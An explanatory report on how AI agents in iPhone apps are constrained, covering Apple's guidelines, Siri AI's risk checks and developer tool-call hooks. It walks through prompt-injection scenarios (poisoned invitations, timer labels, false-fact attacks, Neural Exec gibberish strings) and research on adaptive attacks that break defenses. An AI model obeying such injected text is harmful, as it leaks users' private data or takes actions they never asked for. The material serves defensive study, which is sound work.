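Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require an app to be self-contained. Guideline 2.5.2 forbids an app to read or write data outside its own container, a limit the sandbox already enforces. It also forbids an app to download code that changes its features. An ordinary tool call probably doesn't break this second rule, since the model only selects a function that is already in the app. An agent that writes and runs new programs is much more likely to break it. Guideline 2.5.4 limits background work to purposes such as audio playback and location.

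An agent in an iPhone app can't operate other apps on its own, but it can take some actions. Claude, for example, can delete a reminder by itself if the user has allowed it to. A March 2026 AppleInsider article about OpenAI's plans for a combined app said that an agent in an iPhone app can suggest actions but "can't execute them on its own", which is too strong as a general claim.

Guideline 4.7 covers chatbots and plug-ins that aren't built into the app. The developer is responsible for everything this software does, may not give it access to iOS's own interfaces without Apple's prior permission, and may not share data or privacy permissions with it "without explicit user consent in each instance". That last requirement would come close to requiring confirmation every time an assistant used the calendar, if it were read literally and applied to the assistant's own model. Apple evidently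 doesn't read it that way, since Claude offers "Always allow".

Two privacy rules also apply to assistants. Under Guideline 5.1.1, developers should request only data relevant to the app's core functionality and use pickers and share sheets where possible. Since November 2025, according to Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data*, developers have also had to disclose that they share personal data with third-party AI and get permission for it. This second rule covers the transfer from the app to the AI company, but not any later transfer to someone else if the model follows injected instructions.

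These rules are all conditions for app approval, so they don't block individual tool calls the way the sandbox blocks an app from opening another app's files. Where Apple allows apps to be sold outside the App Store, it applies the self-containment, chatbot and data-minimization rules to those apps too.

In March 2026 Apple began blocking updates to some "vibe coding" apps, which let people create software by describing it to an AI. Two months later, MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* relayed a report from The Information that Apple was designing a system to allow AI agent apps while keeping its security and privacy standards. The report gave no details of how the system would work, but suggested Apple might discuss its plans at the June developer conference.

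The guidelines Apple published that June contained no such system. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the old and new texts sentence by sentence and found nine additions and fifteen modifications. None was a rule for agents, and the wording on downloaded code stayed the same. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) describes changes to the rules on spam, user-generated content and unsolicited messages.

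Apple revised the guidelines again in October. The list of changes on its developer news page still includes no rule for agents. One new guideline, 2.5.19, restates the ban on hidden features and on apps that change what they do after approval. Apple aimed it at deceptive developers, such as those who hide tools for making fake nude images, but it may also affect an honest assistant company whose model gains abilities on the server between reviews.

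On the same page, Apple treats agents as a security problem on the Mac. It plans extra controls on Full Disk Access, a broad permission that iOS lacks, and warns that the risks will "grow substantially" as agents become more capable and autonomous.

The most recent report, Levytam (2026), in *Apple Considers an App Store for AI Agents [Gurman]*, relays news from the journalist Mark Gurman on 6 December that Apple has discussed a separate store for agents. Downloading an iPhone app could automatically install its companion agent. If Apple builds it that way, people could get an agent without choosing to install one, so its initial permissions would matter a great deal.

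## How iOS decides whether Siri may act inside an app

Claude and ChatGPT can't open another app on an iPhone and use it. Siri AI can, if the app's developer has offered actions for it to run, and it can also search content from many apps at once. Apple limits this in two main ways. Settings control which apps Siri AI may read, and a risk check runs before it acts inside an app. (iPhone users in the European Union have neither, because Apple has not released Siri AI there.)

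### What Siri AI can read

At its release in September, Siri AI could search messages, emails and photos and answer questions about the screen. Apple gave it access to more data six weeks later, with iOS 27.2. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), a summary by the privacy site anoni.net, lists the new sources: photos attached in Messages, the attendees of calendar events, voicemails, and Safari's history and Reading List. Siri AI can also recall past conversations with the user.

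Some of these sources give strangers another way to reach the model. For example, anyone with the user's number can leave a voicemail. Recalling past conversations carries a different risk, because injected text from one conversation could return in a later one.

Web pages are harder for an attacker to use. During testing, Siri AI couldn't load a link that a user pasted into it. KNTS reports in *Apple is making Siri AI say no more clearly* that in the second beta of iOS 27, Apple also told the model to refuse such requests outright. The lack of a tool for loading links is better protection than the instruction, because an injection might override the instruction but can't call a tool that doesn't exist. Siri AI still uses information from the web in its answers, so text written by strangers can reach it.

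On-screen awareness, which lets Siri AI answer questions about what is on the screen, weakens the separation between apps in practice. Even if a banking app shares nothing with Spotlight, its visible text goes to the model when the user opens the app and asks Siri AI about a payment. At launch, neither users nor developers could block this for individual apps.

### Excluding an app

The settings at launch were awkward. According to Klosowski's September guide for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, users who wanted to keep Siri AI away from an app's stored content had to find that app's settings and turn off "Show Content in Search". The alternative was to turn Siri AI off and go back to the older Siri.

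iOS 27.2 added a simpler control called Excluded Apps, as Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, describes. The user opens the Siri page in Settings and adds apps to a list. Siri AI then can't read their content, and on-screen awareness stops working in them too. Excluding Messages means Siri AI can no longer read texts aloud or reply to them.

EFF had campaigned for this because it worried that encrypted conversations might leave the phone for processing without the user's knowledge. The setting also protects against injected instructions, perhaps more than any other setting on the phone. Excluding Mail, for instance, cuts the assistant off from a large store of private data and one of the main sources of text written by strangers, two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

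The setting applies to whole apps, so a user can't let Siri AI read email from colleagues while hiding email from strangers. Siri AI can read an app until the user excludes it, so the setting doesn't protect people who never open that page. It also doesn't cover information copied out of an excluded app, so a password copied into Notes is still readable there. Apple's release notes say the setting controls what Siri, Search and suggestions can access, but don't specify which of an excluded app's actions Siri can still run.

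Google's Gemini assistant on Android has the opposite default for connected apps, since the user chooses which to add. But users can't set its access to notifications and the screen app by app. According to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*, a user who leaves that access on can't exclude just one messaging app.

### From an app's action to a Siri tool

Apple's engineers explained the check before an action in *Secure your app*, the June talk that introduced Loose Leaf. The app has an action that deletes a photo. It reaches Siri AI, and either runs or doesn't, as follows:

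1. The developer writes the action as an App Intent and adopts Apple's app schema for deleting photos. This makes the action available to Siri's model as a tool.
2. The action inherits risk metadata from the schema. This is Apple's internal record of the side effects that actions of this type can have. The developer doesn't write it.
3. The user makes a request, and the model chooses the tool and its arguments, such as which photos to delete.
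4. Before the action runs, iOS passes the metadata to a risk evaluation component. The component also receives information about the current state of the system and combines the two into an overall risk.
5. If the risk is high, iOS asks the user to confirm.
6. If the user confirms, the app's code runs. If the user declines, iOS never calls it.

Apple lists three kinds of side effects that raise the risk: deleting things on the device, sending data out, and changing content the user shares with other people.

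The risk evaluation addresses part of the confused deputy problem. When an assistant reads the calendar, iOS checks only whether the app has calendar permission, regardless of what led to the request. The risk evaluation also depends on the circumstances in which the model chose the action. It runs outside the model, so instructions in an email can't turn it off just by persuading the model.

Apple doesn't describe any step that compares the action with the user's request, so passing the check doesn't show that the user wanted the action. The app can't easily tell either. When Loose Leaf receives a valid call from iOS to delete certain photos, the call looks the same whether the idea came from the user or from a stranger's email.

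Apple also does not promise that Siri will ask for confirmation before acting. In the Apple forum thread *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, a developer asks how to get Siri to double-check a deletion. An Apple engineer replies that for actions with a schema, Siri "may automatically confirm intents with side effects, like deletions." The June talk likewise describes confirmations as *more likely* for high-risk actions.

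A developer who always wants a confirmation can request one in the action's code. This check is deterministic, so it runs whatever the result of the risk evaluation. For irreversible actions, that seems worth an occasional redundant question. Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* confirms that developers can add these safeguards themselves as well as rely on the automatic ones.

The check covers actions, so Siri AI could presumably search the user's old messages without a prompt, because searching deletes nothing and sends nothing to an outsider. An injection could then make Siri AI gather private data freely, and the check would apply only when the model tried to do something with that data.

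### Deleting a photo and setting a timer

An injected instruction to delete photos is relatively easy to stop. Suppose the user asks Siri AI to summarize outside content that contains hidden instructions to delete their photos. The model calls Loose Leaf's deletion tool, whose schema marks the action as destructive, so iOS will probably ask for confirmation. The user asked for a summary, so the question about deleting photos is plainly out of place, and they decline.

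A more careful attacker would wait for a request that already involves deletion. If the user asks Siri AI to delete three blurry photos and an injection changes which three, iOS may still ask for confirmation, but the user will be expecting it. The confirmation helps only if it shows the selected photos and the user looks at them. Apple's talk doesn't cover what the confirmation shows.

Setting a timer is risky because an injection can leave instructions for a later request in the timer's optional text label. The unwanted alarm itself might annoy someone, but it causes no loss.

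Whether iOS asks for confirmation depends on the state of the system. A fixed risk rating would work badly for timers, because a low rating would let attackers use timer labels freely and a high one would make iOS ask for confirmation every time someone set a timer. A sensible rule would be to let a timer run when the prompt contains only the user's spoken request, and to ask for confirmation when it also contains a stranger's email. Apple hasn't said it uses this rule, but it introduced the dynamic part of the evaluation to handle cases like this.

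Even that rule could miss the second half of the attack. When the user later asks about their timers, the model receives only a label from the user's own phone. To detect the attack, iOS would have to treat the label as untrusted, either because it has a record of where the text came from or because it treats all stored text that way.

### When the phone is locked

Siri also works from the lock screen, so someone who steals the phone can talk to it. Apple's defense is an authentication policy, which determines whether an action can run before the user unlocks the device.

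Developers set the policy for actions they design themselves. An action that adopts a schema gets a default policy, which Apple chose based on how sensitive the schema and the data it handles are. Developers can make the default stricter but not weaker. If the photo-deletion schema requires an unlocked phone and Loose Leaf's developer tries to drop that requirement, the app won't build, and the error message shows the least strict policy allowed.

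This minimum is firmer than the confirmation system because it doesn't depend on a risk score, and a careless developer can't ship an app that ignores it. But it gives little protection against injected instructions, because most people have unlocked their phone when they ask Siri AI about their email. If someone asked Siri AI to read out a new message while the phone was locked, the minimum would stop an injection in the message from triggering the protected actions.

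Apple also has to implement the policy correctly. *Apple открыла Siri AI всем разработчикам. Но простым пользователям придётся подождать* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes a warning in Apple's notes for the iOS 27.3 beta. Siri AI may sometimes show an app's data without asking the user to unlock the phone, even when the developer requires unlocking. The flaw affects a rule that is supposed to hold regardless of what the model does, though it is in a test version and Antipov reports no confirmed attacks.

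### Actions without a schema

Until November, Siri AI could use a developer's action only if it fit one of Apple's schemas. On 3 November, Apple released a preview with the iOS 27.3 beta that removes this restriction. *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Siri AI will be able to run any custom action a developer has built, such as booking a table or placing an order. Developers can only test this internally for now, but *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that App Store submissions open in the spring.

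The preview leaves unclear how iOS checks the risk of actions without schemas, because Apple's June explanation attaches the risk metadata to schemas. The schema for deleting photos, for example, records that photos may be lost, but a custom action called "complete order" has no schema to provide such a record, even though it may spend the user's money. iOS could treat every custom action as risky or estimate the risk from the developer's description, but the June explanation covers neither approach. According to the forum answer about deletions, developers should request confirmation themselves when an action has no schema.

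The preview also introduces skills, which are text files in an app with instructions that Siri AI follows to combine several actions. Federico Viticci of MacStories, whom Tsai quotes, examined the beta's code and found that Siri AI can load a skill's instructions while working on a request. Apple already includes three skills of its own, including one for selecting and editing text in Notes.

Skills make it harder for Siri's model to tell instructions from data, because it must now follow some text written by outside companies and ignore instructions in other outside text. A skill comes inside an app that Apple can review, so it is a much safer source than an email. But a badly written or dishonest skill might still steer Siri AI in ways the user didn't ask for.

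The preview does limit which apps an injected instruction can use. Gubarenko (2026), in *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26*, a write-up of answers from Apple's engineers, explains that an app's tools are available only when the user has named the app or has it on screen, when the app is running a Live Activity (a display that tracks something in progress, such as a taxi ride), or when a search has returned something from the app.

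The search condition looks like the weakest of these conditions. If a stranger sends the user malicious text through an app, and Siri AI finds it while answering a question, Siri AI could receive that text and the app's tools at the same time. An action may also run without the app opening, so the user might not see anything happen.

Apple limits each app to 40 such tools and makes developers opt in, even for actions they already offer elsewhere on the phone. Its engineers said the opt-in was for reliability, since Siri has to choose the right tool for loosely worded requests. The opt-in also has a security benefit, because Siri's model can't use an action written years ago for another purpose unless the developer allows it.

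### The planted invitation, with Siri AI

In this example, a stranger's calendar invitation again has instructions in its notes, but this time the user asks Siri AI about the week ahead. The table covers the case where the model obeys the instructions and the user has excluded no apps. Its entries are inferred from Apple's documentation rather than observed in an attack.

| What the attacker wants | What stands in the way |
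|---|---|
| Files from the user's banking app | The sandbox, unless the bank shares them with Siri AI |
| Existing texts and emails, read into the prompt | Probably nothing |
| A message to the attacker | A confirmation, if iOS judges the risk to be high |
| Deleted photos | A confirmation, which is likely but not guaranteed |
| Instructions stored in a timer's label | A confirmation, depending on the state of the system |
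| A false answer about the week | Nothing |

Siri AI can read the user's texts and emails, which Claude couldn't do on the phone, so the risk is much greater if the model is misled. Siri AI's defenses apply later, when it tries to act. Claude's compose sheet ensures that a person taps Send, while Siri AI's risk evaluation decides whether to involve a person.

### What Apple hasn't disclosed

How well those defenses work depends on details that Apple has not disclosed. Apple has described what goes into the risk evaluation, but not how it produces a score or what score counts as high. The component might use fixed rules, a second model, or both. Fixed rules would be easier to audit and harder to manipulate, while a second model might handle unfamiliar situations better.

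The "system state" is equally vague. It presumably includes whether the prompt contains untrusted content, since Apple's engineers mention the damage an action can do in a "poisoned context". But they don't define when a context counts as poisoned, or say whether the phone's location, the time of day or the user's recent actions matter. The secrecy may be justified, since attackers would also read a full description, but it leaves developers unable to predict when their users will be asked for confirmation.

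Apple has not published how often the check misses an attack or how often it interrupts a legitimate request. A check that asked about every action would interrupt every legitimate request, and it would catch every risky action only as long as users kept reading the questions.

Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026) is more confident when it describes the defenses in general. The approach it describes is to restrict what the model can do and to have the model treat untrusted content as material to work on instead of as commands. Software can enforce the restrictions, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a language model will treat content only as data, as the National Cyber Security Centre explains in its comparison with SQL. In the June talk, Apple calls indirect prompt injection an unsolved research problem and tells developers to rely on deterministic measures first.

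Users also lack a clear record of what Siri AI has done. In Apple's *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asks whether there is a supported audit trail that would let an app show which actions Siri AI took and when. An Apple engineer sent the developer to another forum without answering. The nearest substitute is the Siri app's history, which Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* describes as a chronological list of conversations that syncs across the user's devices. It could help a user work out what went wrong, but it isn't designed to log tool calls, and users can set it to delete old entries automatically.

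Independent tests could settle some of this without Apple's help, but none that measures how Siri AI responds to injected instructions appears to have been published since the September release. Reviewers have concentrated on whether it is useful. In one of the larger tests, covered in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026), the technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests. A test like that can show whether Siri AI does what its owner asks, but testing whether it follows injected instructions requires including an attacker's text.

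### Why Private Cloud Compute doesn't solve this

Apple's strongest promises about Siri AI concern the servers that process requests too demanding for the phone. At a media event in June, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, responded to worries about Google's part in the new system by saying of users' requests, "They're never stored. They're never accessible to anyone" (Bloomberg Government, *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, 2026).

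Private Cloud Compute rests on five requirements:

- **Stateless computation:** a server uses the data only to answer the request and doesn't keep it.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** technology, not company policy, must enforce the protections.
- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's staff have no special way into a running server that would bypass the protections.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't single out one user's data without attempting a broad attack on the whole system.
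- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can inspect the software and check that the servers run it.

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 announcement, explains the second requirement with the example of a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming traffic among servers. If the load balancer decrypts that traffic, outsiders can't easily tell what it might do with users' data during debugging. Apple therefore doesn't let the system's core protections depend on such a machine.

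Apple took extra precautions when it extended the system to Google's data centers. It keeps a permanent, tamper-evident record of the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak data if compromised, technology from at least two independent vendors must verify the software. An iPhone will trust only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple said in June that the Google-hosted part would gain the full set of protections gradually over the summer.

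These commitments protect the user from whoever runs the servers, but a prompt injection attack can succeed even when the servers work as promised. The phone sends an encrypted request that includes an email containing the attacker's instructions. The server decrypts the request and runs the model, which returns a tool call to forward the user's messages to the attacker. The server then deletes the data as Apple promised, but the attacker still gets the messages if the phone carries out the tool call.

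In June 2026, soon after Apple's announcement, critics accepted that private processing probably protects data from the company doing the processing, but objected that an assistant becomes useful only when it deals with the outside world. For example, someone might ask for a restaurant that would suit a friend who has mentioned a pregnancy in a private message. A search for suitable menus could reveal the pregnancy to the search company, even with no attacker involved. Once strangers can also send text to the assistant, they can use the same outward channels.

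The criticism is right about what Private Cloud Compute covers. It is less conclusive about how much data Siri AI would leak. That depends on which outside services Siri AI can contact and how well the risk check works, and private processing doesn't determine either.

Some users want Siri AI to run without servers, and EFF has asked Apple for an on-device option like Samsung's. When an organization's administrator asked for something similar, Apple replied that administrators can't allow only the on-device features, though they can turn off individual features. An on-device option would improve privacy but wouldn't stop injected instructions.

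## Checks that app developers can put around a model's tool calls

iOS weighs the risk of an action before Siri AI runs it, but when an app runs its own agent, any check on a tool call has to come from the developer.

The Foundation Models framework lets developers add these checks through lifecycle event modifiers. A developer attaches a function to a modifier, and the framework runs it at a fixed point in the agent's loop. Apple demonstrates two modifiers. A function attached to onToolCall runs after the model produces a tool call and before the tool runs. A function attached to historyTransform runs before each inference, meaning each time the model processes the conversation. Both functions run every time, whatever the model outputs, but how much they protect depends on the code the developer writes in them.

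### Stopping a tool call

Ordering tea costs money, so Apple's sample code makes Loose Leaf ask the user before every order. Whenever the model calls a tool, the function attached to onToolCall checks the tool's name and, if it is the ordering tool, asks the user to confirm. If the user declines, the function throws an error and the ordering code never runs. This check is deterministic, so even if an injected instruction gets the model to call the tool, the framework still asks the user.

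The guarantee covers only the tools the developer names. In Apple's sample, every tool except the ordering tool runs without confirmation, including the one that posts to the public feed, where private data could leak. If a developer copies this sample and later adds a payment tool, that tool will also run without confirmation unless the developer names it. It would be safer to require confirmation for every tool except a few harmless ones.

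Developers also write the confirmation question, and a poorly written one can mislead the user. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three coding agents that ask the user before running a command. Planted text led the agents to mistake a stranger's comment for one by a project's maintainer. The reasoning displayed with the question repeated the mistake, which gave the user a false reason to approve. Loose Leaf's developer can reduce this risk by taking the quantity, price and delivery address in the question directly from the order and leaving out any explanation the model wrote.

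Sources disagree about what happens after a refusal. Apple's talk says that control returns to the loop, but a developer on Apple's forum reports that the error ends the model's whole turn. Ravi, in *What is the proper way to intercept tool calls*, describes putting the check inside each tool instead. The tool checks its arguments and returns a message that confirmation is needed, and the app places the order only after the user approves. Meanwhile, the model can keep planning the party. But the approval has to come from a button in the app, because a misled model could output a false claim that the user had agreed.

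Ending the turn may be better anyway. If the user has just refused to buy tea they never asked for, the conversation probably contains an injection, and the model will process it again if it continues.

### Editing what the model sees

Apple uses historyTransform to remove private data and to mark text as untrusted.

Redaction replaces sensitive details with a placeholder. Apple's example is the personal information in a user's past tea orders. If a phone number never reaches the model, the model can't leak it, even if an injection misleads it. But redaction is only as reliable as the code that finds the data. A simple rule can recognize a card number by its format, but it will probably miss a delivery note that says "leave it next door, I'm in hospital until Friday". Redaction also can't protect data the task needs, such as the calendar when an agent is looking for a free afternoon.

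An app's code can check a model's output as well as its input. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine defense configurations against more than 20,000 attacks from a system that learned from its failed attempts. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the filter was guarding particular embedded secrets, which are easier for software to recognize than everything private in someone's calendar. In an agent, the filter would also have to check the arguments of tool calls, since data can leave through those without appearing in any answer.

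Marking text as untrusted is called spotlighting. Apple's sample puts tags around posts from Loose Leaf's public feed so the model can tell they came from outside. Apple classes this as a probabilistic mitigation because an attacker could write an injection that negates the tags. The framework always runs the code that adds the tags, but the model may still follow instructions in the tagged text.

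Tags are also easy to imitate. Choi and colleagues tested whether text inside a message could make a model misread where one record ended and the next began. With JSON data, this worked in 31% to 43% of attempts across six models, even though the planted punctuation was wrong and ordinary software would have ignored it. Deleting exact copies of the tag from incoming posts would therefore not be enough.

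Edits made in historyTransform last for only one inference, so the function needs to apply them again on every pass. Suppose it redacts a phone number, and the model then calls the calendar tool. When the model processes the conversation again to use the result, the phone number will be back if the function edits only the newest entry. For edits that take a long time to compute, Apple provides a way to store the results for the session.

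### When attackers adapt

Spotlighting works much better against attacks written in advance than against attacks adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested it on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks in which planted text is meant to divert an agent. As few as 1% of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded, but the success rate rose above 95% when the researchers used attacks that adapted to the defense.

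The researchers tested 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. Their automated methods repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people.

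Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. The attack success rate against a model specially trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%. Four of the defenses were detectors, separate programs that screen text for attacks. The best of them, PIGuard, let 71% of attacks through. On a subset of scenarios used to compare the automated search with human participants, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

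These figures describe a determined attacker with plenty of computing power and many attempts, so they don't predict how often a single malicious email will work. But repeated attempts are easy against a phone app, because an attacker can install it and practice on their own phone before sending anything to a victim. If the model runs on the device, no server can detect the failed attempts.

Newer tests still find large gaps when the attacker has less information. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses on five models, using an automated attacker that could see only whether each attempt had worked. PIGuard, one of the defenses, had blocked all the ready-made attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Defenses that restrict what an agent may do generally worked better than those that try to recognize malicious text.

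Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user left the choice of action to the content, as in "do what this email asks", than when the user named the action. Developers can apply this finding without new security technology. For example, a button labeled "Find a free afternoon" gives an injection less opportunity to change what the assistant does than a text box where someone types "sort out my party".

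Models have also become better at resisting injected instructions. Human-written attacks from a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this means the problem is solved, using 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools from two unrelated areas. In one, the user asks for a tutoring session, and text in the booking result tries to make the agent record false health readings. Sixteen AI agents worked together on the attacks, with up to 320 tries at each scenario.

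The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 66 of the 100 scenarios. The three older Gemini models resisted in between 1 and 10, and three open-weight models in 1 each. The attacker's ability made a large difference. When attackers were limited to 150 tries, weaker Gemini models didn't break Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario, but Gemini 4 Argon, used as the attacker, broke it in 13. A defense that stops every attack from current models may therefore fail against more capable ones.

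The researchers had turned off Google's protections outside the model, so a finished product might do better. They also chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals, which are harder for a model to recognize as an attack than a request to steal data. Such actions are a fair test for a phone assistant, because even setting a timer can help an attacker.

### Separating the plan from the data

Spotlighting, detectors and special training are all meant to stop a model from following injected instructions. Another approach is to assume that any model reading untrusted text may be misled, and to prevent that model from choosing actions.

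In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model has access to tools but never sees untrusted content, and a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that researchers later found in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to send the document, but the quarantined model has to read the address from the notes. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the assistant sends the document to the attacker.

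Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to close this gap and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps the two models and adds a record of where every piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the steps:

1. The privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
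2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it. The interpreter stores the answer as a value that the privileged model never sees.
4. Every value carries labels that record its sources and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, also written in ordinary code. The policy examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

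In Bob's case, the address has a label showing that it came from the notes. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients, the interpreter can refuse to send the document or ask the user first. The compiler in Hardy's confused deputy story had no record of where a file name came from.

Writing the plan first stops many attacks without any labels. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined 144 pairings of a user's task with an attack in AgentDojo's banking section. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never include, such as a payment when the user had asked only for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan might already include the action the attacker needed. If the user wants to pay someone, for example, the attacker only has to change who gets the money. Stopping that requires labels and policies.

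Choi and colleagues tested attacks that plant false facts instead of instructions, for example by making part of one email look like a separate email from someone the user trusts. An agent running GPT-5.2 with no added defense followed only 0.2% of AgentDojo's injected instructions, but 49.1% of the false-fact attacks succeeded. CaMeL let 25% of the false-fact attacks through when run without its policies, and stopped all 108 attacks with its strictest tracking.

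### The cost in completed tasks

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks in its original evaluation while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later tests largely confirm the security but find a much higher cost. Choi and colleagues measured both for several defenses:

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | False-fact attacks that succeeded |
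|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.5% | 49.1% |
| Random codes in field names | 83.3% | 28.7% |
| Progent, which limits tool calls by policy | 81.4% | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 36.5% | 0% |

Other researchers report similar losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival system, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. When Garby and colleagues turned on CaMeL's policies for the banking tasks, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but the number of tasks it completed fell by about half, to 18 of 48. *SPA* (2026) describes a separate design with comparable rules, which cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%. The exact percentages aren't comparable, because the tests used different models and, in some cases, adapted versions of CaMeL, but a loss of around half the tasks recurs across them.

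The losses occur because people often want an assistant to act on what someone else has written. To pay a bill, for example, the assistant has to take the amount and account number from the bill, so a strict policy blocks the payment whether the bill is real or forged. In the SPA tests, about 53% of runs stopped at the label checks, typically because text from an untrusted source was about to be passed as an argument to a sensitive tool. CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median task took about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as it did with an undefended agent.

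A deterministic check always runs, but it can still be wrong. In its normal mode, CaMeL let through 23.1% of Choi and colleagues' attacks. They traced this to a bug that dropped the labels whenever the quarantined model extracted a value. Garby and colleagues found subtler leaks, in which the program's choices reveal a secret without copying it. An app developer who builds a similar system could easily make the same mistakes.

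Some newer designs recover part of the loss. Garby and colleagues built an agent that completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Its plans can mark a particular piece of content as trusted in advance. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels do little to prevent such attacks, because the user has told the agent to follow the file.

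CaMeL might not stop every attacker who adapts. None of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had this kind of design, and most of the CaMeL tests described here used fixed attacks. The case for CaMeL rests partly on those test results and partly on its structure, which doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack.

### Sending a dinner address

An iPhone app might have its own agent, full calendar access and a built-in messaging service. The user types, "Send Priya the address for Thursday's dinner." Thursday's calendar also contains an invitation from a stranger that includes instructions to send the whole month's events to someone else.

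In an ordinary loop, the model reads both events and then decides what to send and to whom. The app could work differently if its developer borrowed CaMeL's approach:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's sentence. It plans to fetch Thursday's events, extract the dinner's address, find Priya among the user's contacts and send her the address.
2. The app fetches the events and labels them as private and possibly written by strangers.
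3. The quarantined model reads the events and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't fetch the rest of the month or send a message.
4. The app takes Priya's name from the user's request and looks up her details. No text from the calendar influences the recipient.
5. Before sending, the policy confirms that the recipient came from the user. Because the address came from the calendar, the app shows it beside the name of the event and asks the user to approve the message.

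The stranger can no longer choose the recipient or add an action. The invitation might still cause the quarantined model to return a false address, so the last step shows the user where the address came from.

Apple supplies some of the parts for this. The table is based on its documentation, and nobody appears to have tested this particular design.

| Protection | What Apple provides | What the developer must build |
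|---|---|---|
| Limits on the data the app can read | Calendar permission, contacts picker | A tool that fetches only the day requested |
| A stop before each tool call | onToolCall | The rule for each tool and the wording of the question |
| Control over what the model sees | historyTransform | The code that finds and removes private data |
| A model that reads but can't act | Model sessions in which the developer chooses the tools | A session with no tools, and the division of work |
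| Labels showing where data came from | None that Apple describes | The labels and the code that carries them forward |
| Rules on where data may go | None that Apple describes for an app's own agent | The policy, and a check on every argument |

An app with a narrow purpose may not need a model to write the plan. Loose Leaf's developer knows roughly what people will ask for, so ordinary code could fetch the events, call a model only to extract an address, and prepare the message. This would also avoid running programs written by a model, which might conflict with Apple's rule against downloading code that changes an app's features. A general assistant such as Claude can't rely on fixed plans like this, because its users may ask for almost anything.

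Splitting the work between models could also help with privacy. Willison points out that planning takes a capable model, but a smaller one on the user's device can extract facts. On an iPhone, the app could send the user's request to a server and let Apple's on-device model read the calendar. Researchers have misled that model in experiments, but in this role it could only return a wrong address and couldn't send the calendar anywhere.

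## What controlled experiments have measured

The most direct evidence about Apple's on-device model comes from *Rotten Apples*, published in April 2026 by the research lab of RSAC, which runs a large security conference. The researchers made the model output text of an attacker's choosing in 76% of their tests. Press coverage often put that figure next to warnings about health data and personal videos, but the researchers didn't steal any data in those tests.

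### RSAC's attack on the on-device model

The researchers imagined an iOS app that uses Apple's model to process emails, web pages or PDFs. The attacker controls part of that material and has no other access to the phone. The attacker wants to make the app produce harmful output, which RSAC defines as content that the model's safety filters would normally block. One example is a message persuading the user to log in at a fraudulent address.

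Apple has published little about these filters, so the researchers had to infer how they work. Apps can reach the model only through Apple's programming interface, which seems to apply one filter to the input and another to the output. If the input filter detects unsafe content, the request fails before the model runs. If the output filter does, the request fails before the app receives the answer.

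The attack therefore needed two parts. To control the model, the researchers used a technique called Neural Exec, in which an automated search finds strings of text that, when placed around an instruction, make the model follow that instruction and ignore its original task. The strings look like gibberish to a person. They work with many different instructions, so the attacker doesn't have to repeat the search for each one, and they still work in the middle of a passage someone else wrote.

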